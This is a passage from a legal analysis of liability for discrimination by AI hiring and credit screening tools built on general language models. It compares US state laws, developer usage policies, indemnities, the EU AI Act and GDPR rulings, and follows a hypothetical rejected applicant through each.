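| Builds profiles of workers and sells ratings of them | Consumer reporting | It assembles and evaluates information for others |

In September 2025, OpenAI announced plans to open a jobs platform by mid-2026 that would use AI to match employers with workers. Such a service would find candidates for employers, which in Lin's view Workday did not do. As an employment agency, OpenAI could not legally refuse to refer people because of a protected trait. Lin left open whether a claimant can sue an agency over disparate impact, so OpenAI might be liable only for intentional discrimination. If OpenAI also rejected applicants on employers' behalf, it could be their agent too, and having trained the model would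 not change that.

Liability for fine-tuning is less clear. A developer that only lets customers upload training data does little more than provide a tool. But if its engineers help a bank choose the data and decide what counts as a good borrower, it is much easier to argue that the developer participates in credit decisions.

If liability depends on knowledge, a developer that never asks how customers use its model is less likely to be liable than one that investigates. Agency claims based on disparate impact avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the defendant knew.

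### Usage policies and indemnities

The large developers address such uses in their terms. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing and credit without human review. Google's December 2024 policy has a similar rule for automated decisions that harm a person's rights. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires human review and disclosure for uses that include résumé screening. However, Anthropic said these requirements apply to products whose output goes to consumers, not to dealings between businesses, so they may not cover a score that only a recruiter sees.

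The grocery chain's automatic rejections appear to break OpenAI's rule. OpenAI could cut off the vendor, but Whitlock could not sue to enforce a contract between those two companies. In a lawsuit, either side could use the policy. The developer would argue that it had forbidden the use that caused the harm, while the claimant would argue that a company that writes a rule about hiring decisions can foresee that customers will use its model to make them. A rule also does little to protect applicants if the developer never checks compliance with it, particularly if a recruiter can satisfy it by approving a list of rejections with one click.

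Who pays also depends on the contracts. In the standard business terms they published in 2025, these developers promise to defend customers against claims such as copyright infringement, but not against claims that the customer's product discriminates. Customers usually promise to cover the developer if their product or a breach of the rules leads to a lawsuit. Vendors often cap what they owe a deployer at the past year's fees. Under such a cap, if the chain paid $50,000 a year for the screener and settled a class action for $2 million, it would recover $50,000 from the vendor and bear the other $1.95 million.

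Even a generous indemnity leaves the chain liable to Whitlock. The chain can only seek reimbursement from the vendor afterwards, and a court may refuse to order it. The Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that an employer liable under Title VII has no automatic right to make another responsible party share the cost. Appeals courts have disagreed about enforcing written indemnities in cases about disabled access to buildings. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton* (2010), one court stopped a property company from passing its entire liability to its architect, because that would weaken the company's incentive to obey the law. In *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM* (2017), another court let a city enforce an indemnity against a contractor. A deployer that relies on its vendor's indemnity should know which court would interpret it and whether the vendor could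 pay.

### Who should bear the cost

This debate usually starts from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For some biases, that is the model developer. If a general model marks down older applicants in most hiring prompts, the developer could correct the fault once for thousands of products, while each vendor would otherwise have to find and fix it alone. The developer also knows how the model was trained and when it will be changed.

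The case against developer liability is that discrimination depends heavily on how people use a model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that a model often lacks the context needed to tell a harmful use from a harmless one. They were writing mainly about misuse, but the point also applies to discrimination. In Steed and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning data mattered more than the base model's bias, and a higher threshold can make the same scores fail the four-fifths rule. A developer liable for every such result would be responsible for decisions it can't see. It would probably raise its prices or forbid hiring uses altogether, and employers might go back to recruiters with biases of their own.

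Both arguments are sound, but they concern different faults. A developer is much better placed to prevent a bias that appears across ordinary uses of its model than one that comes from a vendor's examples or a chain's threshold. Dividing liability in that way would require evidence of where the bias arose, such as results from the same paired tests on the general model and on the finished tool. Applicants rarely have such evidence, so a strict division could leave them suing the wrong company. It would be better for them if they could recover the whole amount from the deployer or the vendor. Those companies could then pursue the developer, using test results that they can obtain more easily than applicants can.

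Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it even harder to decide who should be liable. The developer earns nothing from most users, can't see how they use the model and can't recall a faulty version. Full liability for later uses could lead developers to stop releasing such models, and it would be hard to enforce against a developer abroad, such as the Chinese company behind Qwen. The case for holding a vendor responsible is stronger when it has its own copy of a model than when it pays for access to a closed one, because it can look for bias inside the model and edit it out.

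## US state laws that divide duties between developers and deployers

Federal discrimination law doesn't mention software companies, so judges have to decide whether a vendor counts as an employer's agent. Several states now have rules written for AI tools, and Colorado's are the most detailed. A 2024 Colorado law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the state repealed that duty before it took effect. The replacement, which applies from January 1, 2027, consists mainly of disclosure duties and rules for how courts divide fault when someone sues under the state's ordinary discrimination law.

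### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was the first comprehensive state AI law in the country, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make an important decision about a person or are a substantial factor in one. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of *algorithmic discrimination*. That term included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, so nobody had to prove intent. The Act counted tool vendors as developers, along with the companies that train models.

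Deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, developers had to publish how they evaluated their systems and reduced bias. They also had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination or was likely to. If a company did all this, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The maximum penalty was $20,000 per violation, and only the attorney general could enforce the Act.

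The word "foreseeable" mattered most for Whitlock, because a vendor that had never tested its screener for age bias could not have used its ignorance as a defense if a careful company would have tested for it.

### The suit by xAI and the Justice Department

Colorado had already postponed the Act's effective date to June 30, 2026 when xAI, which develops the language model Grok, sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9. JURIST reports that xAI accused the state of violating the Constitution by regulating business outside its borders. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department's main claim was that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination.

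Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the government objected to a "carveout" in the definition of algorithmic discrimination for algorithms designed to advance diversity or "redress historic discrimination". On this view, the state punished disparities that hurt one group and excused those that hurt another. The exception was narrower in practice than this suggests. It applied only to the Colorado Act, so an employer that added points to women's scores would still have broken Title VII.

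No court ruled on the argument. *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* (Cole) reports that Weiser agreed not to enforce the Act, and that the judge approved that agreement and let the Justice Department join the suit within hours. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls the pause a temporary restraining order, which makes it sound as if the state had lost a contested motion. Governor Jared Polis then signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14.

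The suit was still pending in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that the suit could delay the new Act. But the new Act has no diversity exception and does not itself ban algorithmic discrimination, so the Justice Department's main objection no longer clearly applies.

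### What developers must document

The signed text of the new Act, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty of reasonable care, although some summaries say the duty survived. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* confirms that the legislature also dropped mandatory risk management programmes and impact assessments.

The Act covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A tool used solely to summarise or organise information for human review generally falls outside the Act. That exclusion could cover a system like the one Rickman tested, whose summaries made women seem to need less care, even though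 a summary can influence an official's decision without scoring anyone.

A developer must give each deployer:

- a statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used in training, so far as the developer knows them
- the tool's known limitations and risks
- instructions for using and monitoring it, and for human review
- the information that the deployer needs for its own notices to applicants

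The developer must also keep its records for three years and report significant updates within a reasonable time, so a deployer should learn when the model behind its screener changes.

None of the listed duties requires a developer to test for bias. A developer must disclose the risks it knows about, so one that has never compared its tool's results for older and younger applicants has less to disclose than a competitor that did and found a gap. The repealed duty of care would have countered this incentive not to test.

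### What a rejected applicant can learn

If the grocery chain were hiring in Colorado, it would have to tell applicants that it uses an automated tool, which it could do with a prominent notice on its jobs page. Within 30 days of rejecting Whitlock, it would have to give her a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it. It would also have to give her a simple way to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data that went into it.

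She would then know that software had scored her, but the Act doesn't entitle her to the selection rates by age or sex that a disparate impact claim needs.

She could also ask for inaccurate personal data to be corrected. If the screener had misread her dates and recorded a forty-month gap, she could have that fixed. She could not demand a change to her score of 64, because the Act excludes opinions, predictions and scores.

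She also has a right to "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. This is much stricter than clicking through a list of rejections. But the chain has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It bought the screener because its recruiters have time for about forty applications, so it would surely argue that reviewing hundreds of rejections on request isn't reasonable.

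Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time to cover every employer, lender and landlord in the state, compliance will depend heavily on companies' own caution.

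### Dividing the fault

The Act creates no new right to sue, but when someone sues under existing state law, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, the court must divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed to the violation. For example, if a woman proves that a screener illegally cost her $40,000 in wages, and the court finds the vendor 60 per cent at fault and the employer 40 per cent, the vendor's share is $24,000 and the employer's is $16,000.

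If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may recover only $16,000. The Act does not create *joint and several liability*, which would let her collect the whole sum from either company, though it preserves any such liability under existing law. Dividing fault is fair to the companies, but it leaves the applicant, who did not choose the vendor, with the risk that the vendor cannot pay.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed, configured or agreed to, and the tool materially influenced the decision. The Act is less clear about whether it makes a developer liable when the underlying discrimination statute would not. A claimant would argue that it does, because it provides that a developer "may be held liable" in a discrimination suit. A developer would answer that this wording only confirms existing liability, since the Act disclaims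 any new right to sue.

The Act also limits how companies can shift this risk by contract. A clause is void if it makes one company cover liability for another's discriminatory conduct, so a vendor could not make the grocery chain pay the vendor's share. Both can still buy insurance. A clause that only caps what a vendor owes for breaking its contract might still be valid, because the Act does not restrict other commercial terms.

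### General-purpose models

Colorado does not exempt foundation models as such. Several narrower provisions nevertheless exclude most developers of general models that other companies adapt.

One provision excludes software that answers people's questions in ordinary language, such as a chatbot, but only if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits using its output for them. The policies that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 probably don't meet the second condition, because they allow many such uses with human review.

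Under the Act, the supplier of a component counts as a developer if it designed, marketed or contracted for the component to be part of a decision-making tool, but not if someone built the component into the tool without the supplier's "actual knowledge". The Act also excludes a developer whose product an unaffiliated company modifies for a different use. A vendor that turns a general model into a screener therefore becomes the developer, and the company that trained the model probably isn't one.

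That would change if the model developer advertised its model for screening résumés or helped the vendor fine-tune it on hiring decisions. The "actual knowledge" requirement also gives a model developer a reason not to ask its customers what they are building.

### The attorney general's rules

The Act left many details to the attorney general, whose office published draft rules on August 11, 2026 and an interim draft on October 6. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), defined a "midstream developer" as one that builds someone else's decision-making technology into its own product, and gave the example of a company that sells an application built on third-party language models. That company would have to obtain, so far as possible, the documentation the Act requires of the model's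 developer and pass it on to its customers. But if the Act doesn't cover the model's developer, that developer owes no such documentation, and the company has none to pass on.

The August draft also required employers to give specific reasons for a rejection. Citing internal standards would not be enough. An employer that relied on a score would have to disclose it, and one that relied on an inference would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. An employer that could not accurately explain the main reasons for a rejection would be breaking the law. Employers using a language model would find this requirement hard to meet, because the model's written explanations are unreliable.

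Business groups objected to much of this at a hearing on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports complaints about the short time to prepare and possible conflicts with existing laws. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months to prepare after the final rules, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The Chamber also opposed requirements to name every data source and give people their final scores, which it said could expose trade secrets and help fraudsters.

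Crenshaw's most substantial objection was to a presumption in the October draft that a tool had influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and then reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter who independently agrees with an accurate tool would trigger the presumption every time. That is a fair criticism of the logic, but the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which only the employer has. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also cite an experiment in which people often followed biased recommendations, which suggests that influence is a sensible starting assumption.

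EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified at the hearing and joined the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, in urging stronger rules. In July, EPIC, CFA, and Fairplay (2026) had pointed to CFA's earlier calls for companies to search for less discriminatory algorithms, a search the Act does not require.

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on November 19. The rules keep a presumption that a score, ranking or recommendation influenced a decision if the deployer reviewed it before or while deciding. The chain's automatic rejections don't need this presumption, because a score below 70 determines the outcome by itself.

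### Illinois, Connecticut, California, New Jersey and Texas

Illinois has a much simpler law, which places duties only on the employer, even if another company built the tool. House Bill 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act. An employer may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, or use zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. It must also give notice that it uses AI for such decisions. The bill does not mention job-relatedness, so it is uncertain whether an employer could defend a tool with a discriminatory effect by showing that it is job-related.

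Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, whose first obligations began on October 1, 2026, bars employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim on the grounds that an automated tool made or shaped the decision. Evidence that an employer tested for bias may count in its favour. According to Mills, employers must also disclose in their legal notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved.

California put similar ideas into employment discrimination regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025. They define an employer's *agent* to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on its behalf, such as screening applicants, even if an automated system does the work. This definition builds on *Raines* and makes a vendor's liability easier to establish. The regulations also make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence. A court can consider how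 good and how recent the testing was, what the results were, and how the company responded. A vendor that wants credit for its tests would probably have to reveal the results, and so give up the privilege that Workday relied on to withhold its own.

Separate rules under California's privacy law take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only businesses that are larger or handle a lot of personal data, and only tools that replace human decision-making. Covered businesses must offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. A hiring tool is exempt from this requirement if it only assesses ability to do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate.

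New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted general regulations on disparate impact, effective December 15, 2025. They are not limited to AI and cover employment, housing, lending and other areas. A practice can break the state's Law Against Discrimination without intent to discriminate. The Division has also said that an employer can be liable even if another company developed its tool. These rules matter more now that federal agencies have abandoned most disparate impact cases.

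Texas House Bill 149, in force since January 1, 2026, instead forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a company gets 60 days to correct a violation.

| Law | Who is bound | For what | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Documents, notices, correction and human review; a share of fault in state discrimination suits | Attorney general; applicants can sue only under existing discrimination law |
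| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | AI with a discriminatory effect, zip codes as proxies, missing notices | State human rights agencies; private suits |
| Connecticut SB 5 (discrimination provisions) | Employers | Existing discrimination law, without the excuse that a tool decided | State human rights commission; private suits |
| California employment rules | Employers with at least five employees, and their agents | Disparate treatment and disparate impact | Civil Rights Department; private suits |
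| New Jersey disparate impact rules | Employers, landlords, lenders and others | Unjustified disparate impact | Division on Civil Rights; private suits |
| Texas HB 149 | Developers and deployers | Intentional discrimination | Attorney general |

### One screener in six states

Suppose the grocery chain uses the same screener in all six states, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply in each. In each state, the screener rejects 300 men and 600 women, so 70 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women pass, an impact ratio of 0.57. The vendor built the tool by writing instructions for a general model. Nobody intended the disparity, and the chain has no evidence that the scores predict job performance.

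In Illinois, rejected women can file a charge against the chain with the state and eventually sue, and the chain can't escape responsibility by blaming the vendor. The result is much the same in Connecticut, although the chain could cite tests for bias in its defense. Those tests would help little if they were old or covered a different version of the model.

New Jersey would also hold the chain responsible unless it could justify the screener. The vendor could be sued too, because the state's discrimination law covers anyone who aids a violation. A claimant would have to show that the vendor did more than sell a tool that turned out to be discriminatory.

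Women could most easily sue the chain and the vendor together in California. The vendor fits the definition of an agent because its tool did the screening, and poor testing would count against both companies.

In Colorado, a woman would first have to prove discrimination under the state's existing statute. The court would then divide the fault. Most of it would probably fall on the vendor if the vendor's instructions penalised gaps in employment, but the chain would bear most of it if the chain had added that criterion against the vendor's documentation. The attorney general could act separately if either company had failed to provide the required documents or notices, but those penalties would not compensate the women.

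In Texas, neither company would be liable under the 2025 AI law, because nobody intended to discriminate. Women could still sue the chain under the state's older employment discrimination statute, which allows disparate impact claims. The AI law adds little for them unless the bias is deliberate, which is rare.

The company that trained the general model would probably not be liable in any of the six states. Colorado's Act comes closest to covering it, but could apply only if the company had designed or marketed its model for such decisions and knew that the vendor was using it in the screener.

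### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can *pre-empt*, or override, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for discouraging, challenging and possibly pre-empting state AI laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Barnes & Thornburg reports that the order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court. The suit against Colorado appears to be the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law.

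The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force models to produce false results in order to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. That could be a problem for a model that reports facts, but a hiring score is a prediction or a judgement. Whitlock's score of 64 is accurate only to the extent that it reflects how well she would coordinate deliveries, so removing an irrelevant penalty for back surgery would make it more accurate. A law that lets employers defend job-related tools also doesn't require them to abandon an accurate score merely because groups score differently.

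In March 2026 the White House followed the order by asking Congress, in a legislative framework, to replace burdensome state AI laws with a national standard. Congress had not enacted one by early December. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the other states' laws remain in force and Colorado's replacement is due to start on January 1. Colorado's repeal has given the administration much of what it wanted there without a court ruling.

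A future federal law might not affect all six states equally. It could easily displace Illinois's ban, which applies specifically to AI. New Jersey's disparate impact rules would be harder to displace because they also cover paper tests. Title VII also expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something it forbids. But the president's April 2025 order against disparate impact directed the attorney general to determine whether federal law pre-empts state disparate impact laws or whether they are unconstitutional.

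## Developers and deployers under EU and UK law

If Whitlock had applied to a German branch of the grocery chain, the company could not have argued that age discrimination law protects only employees, because EU law expressly covers recruitment. EU law is also stricter than US law about tools that react to a protected trait, since a claimant does not have to prove intent. But she would still struggle to find out how the screener scored her. The EU's AI Act sets duties for each company in the supply chain, but it gives her no right to compensation, and its main rules for hiring and lending tools don't apply until December 2, 2027.

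### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under the EU's equality directives, *direct discrimination* means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that would put people with that trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An employer can justify direct discrimination only in narrow cases, although the rules on age are looser. The directives contain no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

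In *Dekker* (1990), a case about an employer that refused to hire a pregnant woman, the EU's Court of Justice held that liability for discrimination does not depend on fault. So if a screener scores the same résumé lower under a Turkish name than under a German one, lack of intent is a poor defence for the employer. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers have been too quick to treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination. The classification matters because an employer has much less scope to justify a tool that discriminates directly.

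A penalty for employment gaps would usually be indirect discrimination. The chain could say it needs to reduce hundreds of applications to about forty, which is a legitimate aim. It would also have to show that the scores help pick suitable people and that a less harmful method would not work.

The directives require member states to pass laws that bind public and private employers. EU rules on race and sex also cover goods and services, including credit, but the directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only employment. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which member states have had to apply since November 20, 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars lenders from discriminating on any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age, though they may offer different terms for objective reasons. None of these directives mentions software suppliers,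 so a claim against a vendor or model developer depends on national law.

### An applicant who cannot see the tool

The claimant must first establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer, which must prove that it did not discriminate.

Suppose 1,000 people under 50 and 1,000 older people applied to the chain, and 500 of the younger group and 350 of the older group passed. Whitlock could probably use those figures to raise the presumption of discrimination, and the chain would then have to justify a score that it can't explain. Without them, her only evidence would be her age and a rejection email.

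The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-415/10* (2012) shows how hard the first step can be. Galina Meister, a Russian systems engineer born in 1961, applied twice to a German company advertising for an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She suspected discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person it had hired.

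The Court held that EU law gave Meister no right to that information. But a national court may count an employer's refusal to disclose anything, along with the claimant's evident qualifications, towards a presumption of discrimination, and it may also accept statistics. Veldman (2012), in *Het kip-ei-probleem van prima facie bewijs bij discriminatie* ("the chicken-and-egg problem of prima facie evidence of discrimination"), doubted that national courts could protect claimants properly without a right to information. The doubt was reasonable, because Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's claim in 2013.

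An older case, *Danfoss* (1989), offers claimants more. Women at a Danish company earned less than men on average, under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove that such an opaque system did not discriminate. A claimant could ask a court to apply the same reasoning to a language model. However, the women in *Danfoss* had average pay figures, and a rejected applicant rarely has anything comparable.

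### A bank that turns a chatbot into a loan screener

The AI Act of 2024 assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A tool vendor is normally the provider of its screener, and the company that trained the underlying model is the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*. The Act treats hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits as *high-risk* uses. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex than this division of roles.

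Suppose a bank licenses a general chatbot to answer customers' questions. Its staff then instruct the chatbot to score consumer loan applications from 0 to 100, and the bank refuses everyone who scores below 50.

A bank that changes the purpose of a general AI system so that the system becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties under the EU AI Act (*Article 25*, European Commission AI Act Service Desk). It also has a deployer's duties because it uses the system. The result would be much the same if the bank paid for access to a foundation model and built its own screener, because it would then be the provider from the start.

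The chatbot's supplier stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the bank to comply. The 2026 amendments require it to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the bank targeted access for testing. The supplier can avoid these obligations with a sentence in its terms of use clearly specifying that customers may not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, which could leave the bank with all the duties but little information. OpenAI's 2025 policy may not be clear enough to have this effect, because it allows such uses with human review.

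A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it. This requirement has no such opt-out and applies even to general-purpose models released under an open-source licence. The bank could argue that it is entitled to an agreement regardless of the terms of use, but in practice it might have to find another supplier.

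Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give information to companies that build the model into their own systems. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), this information must let those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. The minimum list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* includes the model's intended tasks and the type and origin of its training data, but not the results of bias tests. The developer must describe its methods for detecting bias, but only in a separate file for regulators. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both requirements unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

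Fine-tuning would make the bank the provider of the model itself only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the bank would have to fine-tune it on roughly 5 trillion to reach that threshold, and 50,000 loan files of 2,000 tokens each contain only 100 million.

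The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 10* requires the bank, as provider, to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the bank will use the tool. If the provider did not train a model to develop the system, these rules apply only to the testing data. A bank that only wrote instructions for a chatbot might argue that it falls into this category, although the chatbot inside its system is a trained model.

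Article 10 sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require the bank to publish selection rates. The bank also does not need the outside auditor that New York City requires of employers, because providers of hiring and credit tools assess their own compliance.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the bank, as deployer, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and stop using the tool.

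The bank must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires it to identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, and what it will do if those risks materialise. It must send the results to the regulator. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not apply to the grocery chain, although losing a job can matter more than being refused a loan.

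### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the starting date for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems when it came into force on July 27, 2026. The EU had not finished the technical standards that companies need in order to comply, and many countries had not set up their regulators. Many guides to the Act still give the old starting date of August 2, 2026.

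| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Model developer's duty to inform companies that build on its model (Article 53) | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
| Permission for deployers to use sensitive data to look for bias (Article 4a) | July 27, 2026 |
| Commission's power to fine developers of general models | August 2, 2026 |
| Duties for hiring, credit and benefits tools (Articles 10 and 25 to 27) | December 2, 2027 |
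| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

A private company's older system may be exempt from these duties for much longer. If a vendor first sells a screener in November 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing the foundation model counts as such a change. It should, because a new model can reverse the direction of a bias. If it does count, few tools built on someone else's closed model could keep the exemption for long, because developers retire old models.

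Data protection law restricts the use of *special categories* of data, such as ethnic origin and health, which makes it harder to test for bias. Article 4a now lets deployers use such data to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It does not require them to look for bias, and it bars them from giving other parties access to the data, which makes it difficult for small employers to pool ethnicity records with their vendor. Age and sex are not special categories, so the chain could compare pass rates by age under the ordinary rules.

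Companies that break the high-risk rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but none of the money goes to the people a tool rejected. The European Parliament and Council extended these fines to suppliers that fail to cooperate under Article 25.

### The two liability directives

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people claim compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

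The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. According to Lexaris, the directive treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product and AI system providers as manufacturers. It also covers makers of defective components, and a foundation model could count as a component.

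But the directive compensates only certain kinds of harm. Parltrack's *Liability for defective products* lists death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property, and the directive also covers the loss of personal data files. Recital 24 of the text published by the Council of the European Union (2024) gives pure economic loss and discrimination as examples of harm that "should not by themselves trigger liability under this Directive". Whitlock therefore could not use it to recover lost wages. If the rejection had caused diagnosed depression, she could try to claim for that, but she would have to show that the screener was less safe than people are entitled to expect, a test better suited to faulty cars than to biased scores.

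### SCHUFA and the companies upstream

Data protection law gives a claimant a better chance against a vendor. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. In most cases it must also let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

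SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan because of a low score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. On December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that people would lose protection if only the bank's final step counted, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

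The *SCHUFA* ruling matters most for vendors that add their own data about applicants or use the results for their own purposes. SCHUFA ran its own database and decided how to use it, which made it a *controller* under the GDPR. A vendor that scores résumés only on an employer's instructions is usually a *processor*, even if its score automatically leads to a rejection. The employer is then the controller and has made the automated decision itself, so the claimant doesn't need the ruling.

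The SCHUFA ruling is unlikely to apply to the developer of a general model. The model produces the score, but the developer does not choose to score anyone and usually can't know how strongly a lender relies on the result. A developer that sold its own credit score would be in much the same position as SCHUFA.

One weakness of the ruling is that a vendor's legal status depends on what its customers do with its scores. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that refuses everyone who scores below 50, but only as advice at a bank whose staff read every file. A careful vendor would therefore ask its customers how they use its scores.

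A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 27, 2025), helps applicants get information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated system actually used their data. It suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. For Whitlock, the explanation could be that she would have scored 73 without the gap in her employment. *Meister* did not entitle her to that information, though she would still lack the pass rates for other applicants.

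Article 86 of the AI Act also entitles people to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). It is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it covers decisions based on a system's output even if a person made them. AlgoSoc describes it as a fallback for people who have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. The amendments did not postpone Article 86, but the rules that define high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, so a claim before then would be uncertain.

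The GDPR also lets people claim compensation, including for distress. If a controller and a processor are both responsible for the same unlawful processing, each is liable for the whole amount. An applicant who wins can therefore collect the full sum from whichever company can pay, a protection that Colorado's 2026 Act does not create. But she must prove a breach of data protection law and actual damage, and an accurate, properly explained score may not breach that law even if it is discriminatory.

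### Employers, agents and helpers under the Equality Act

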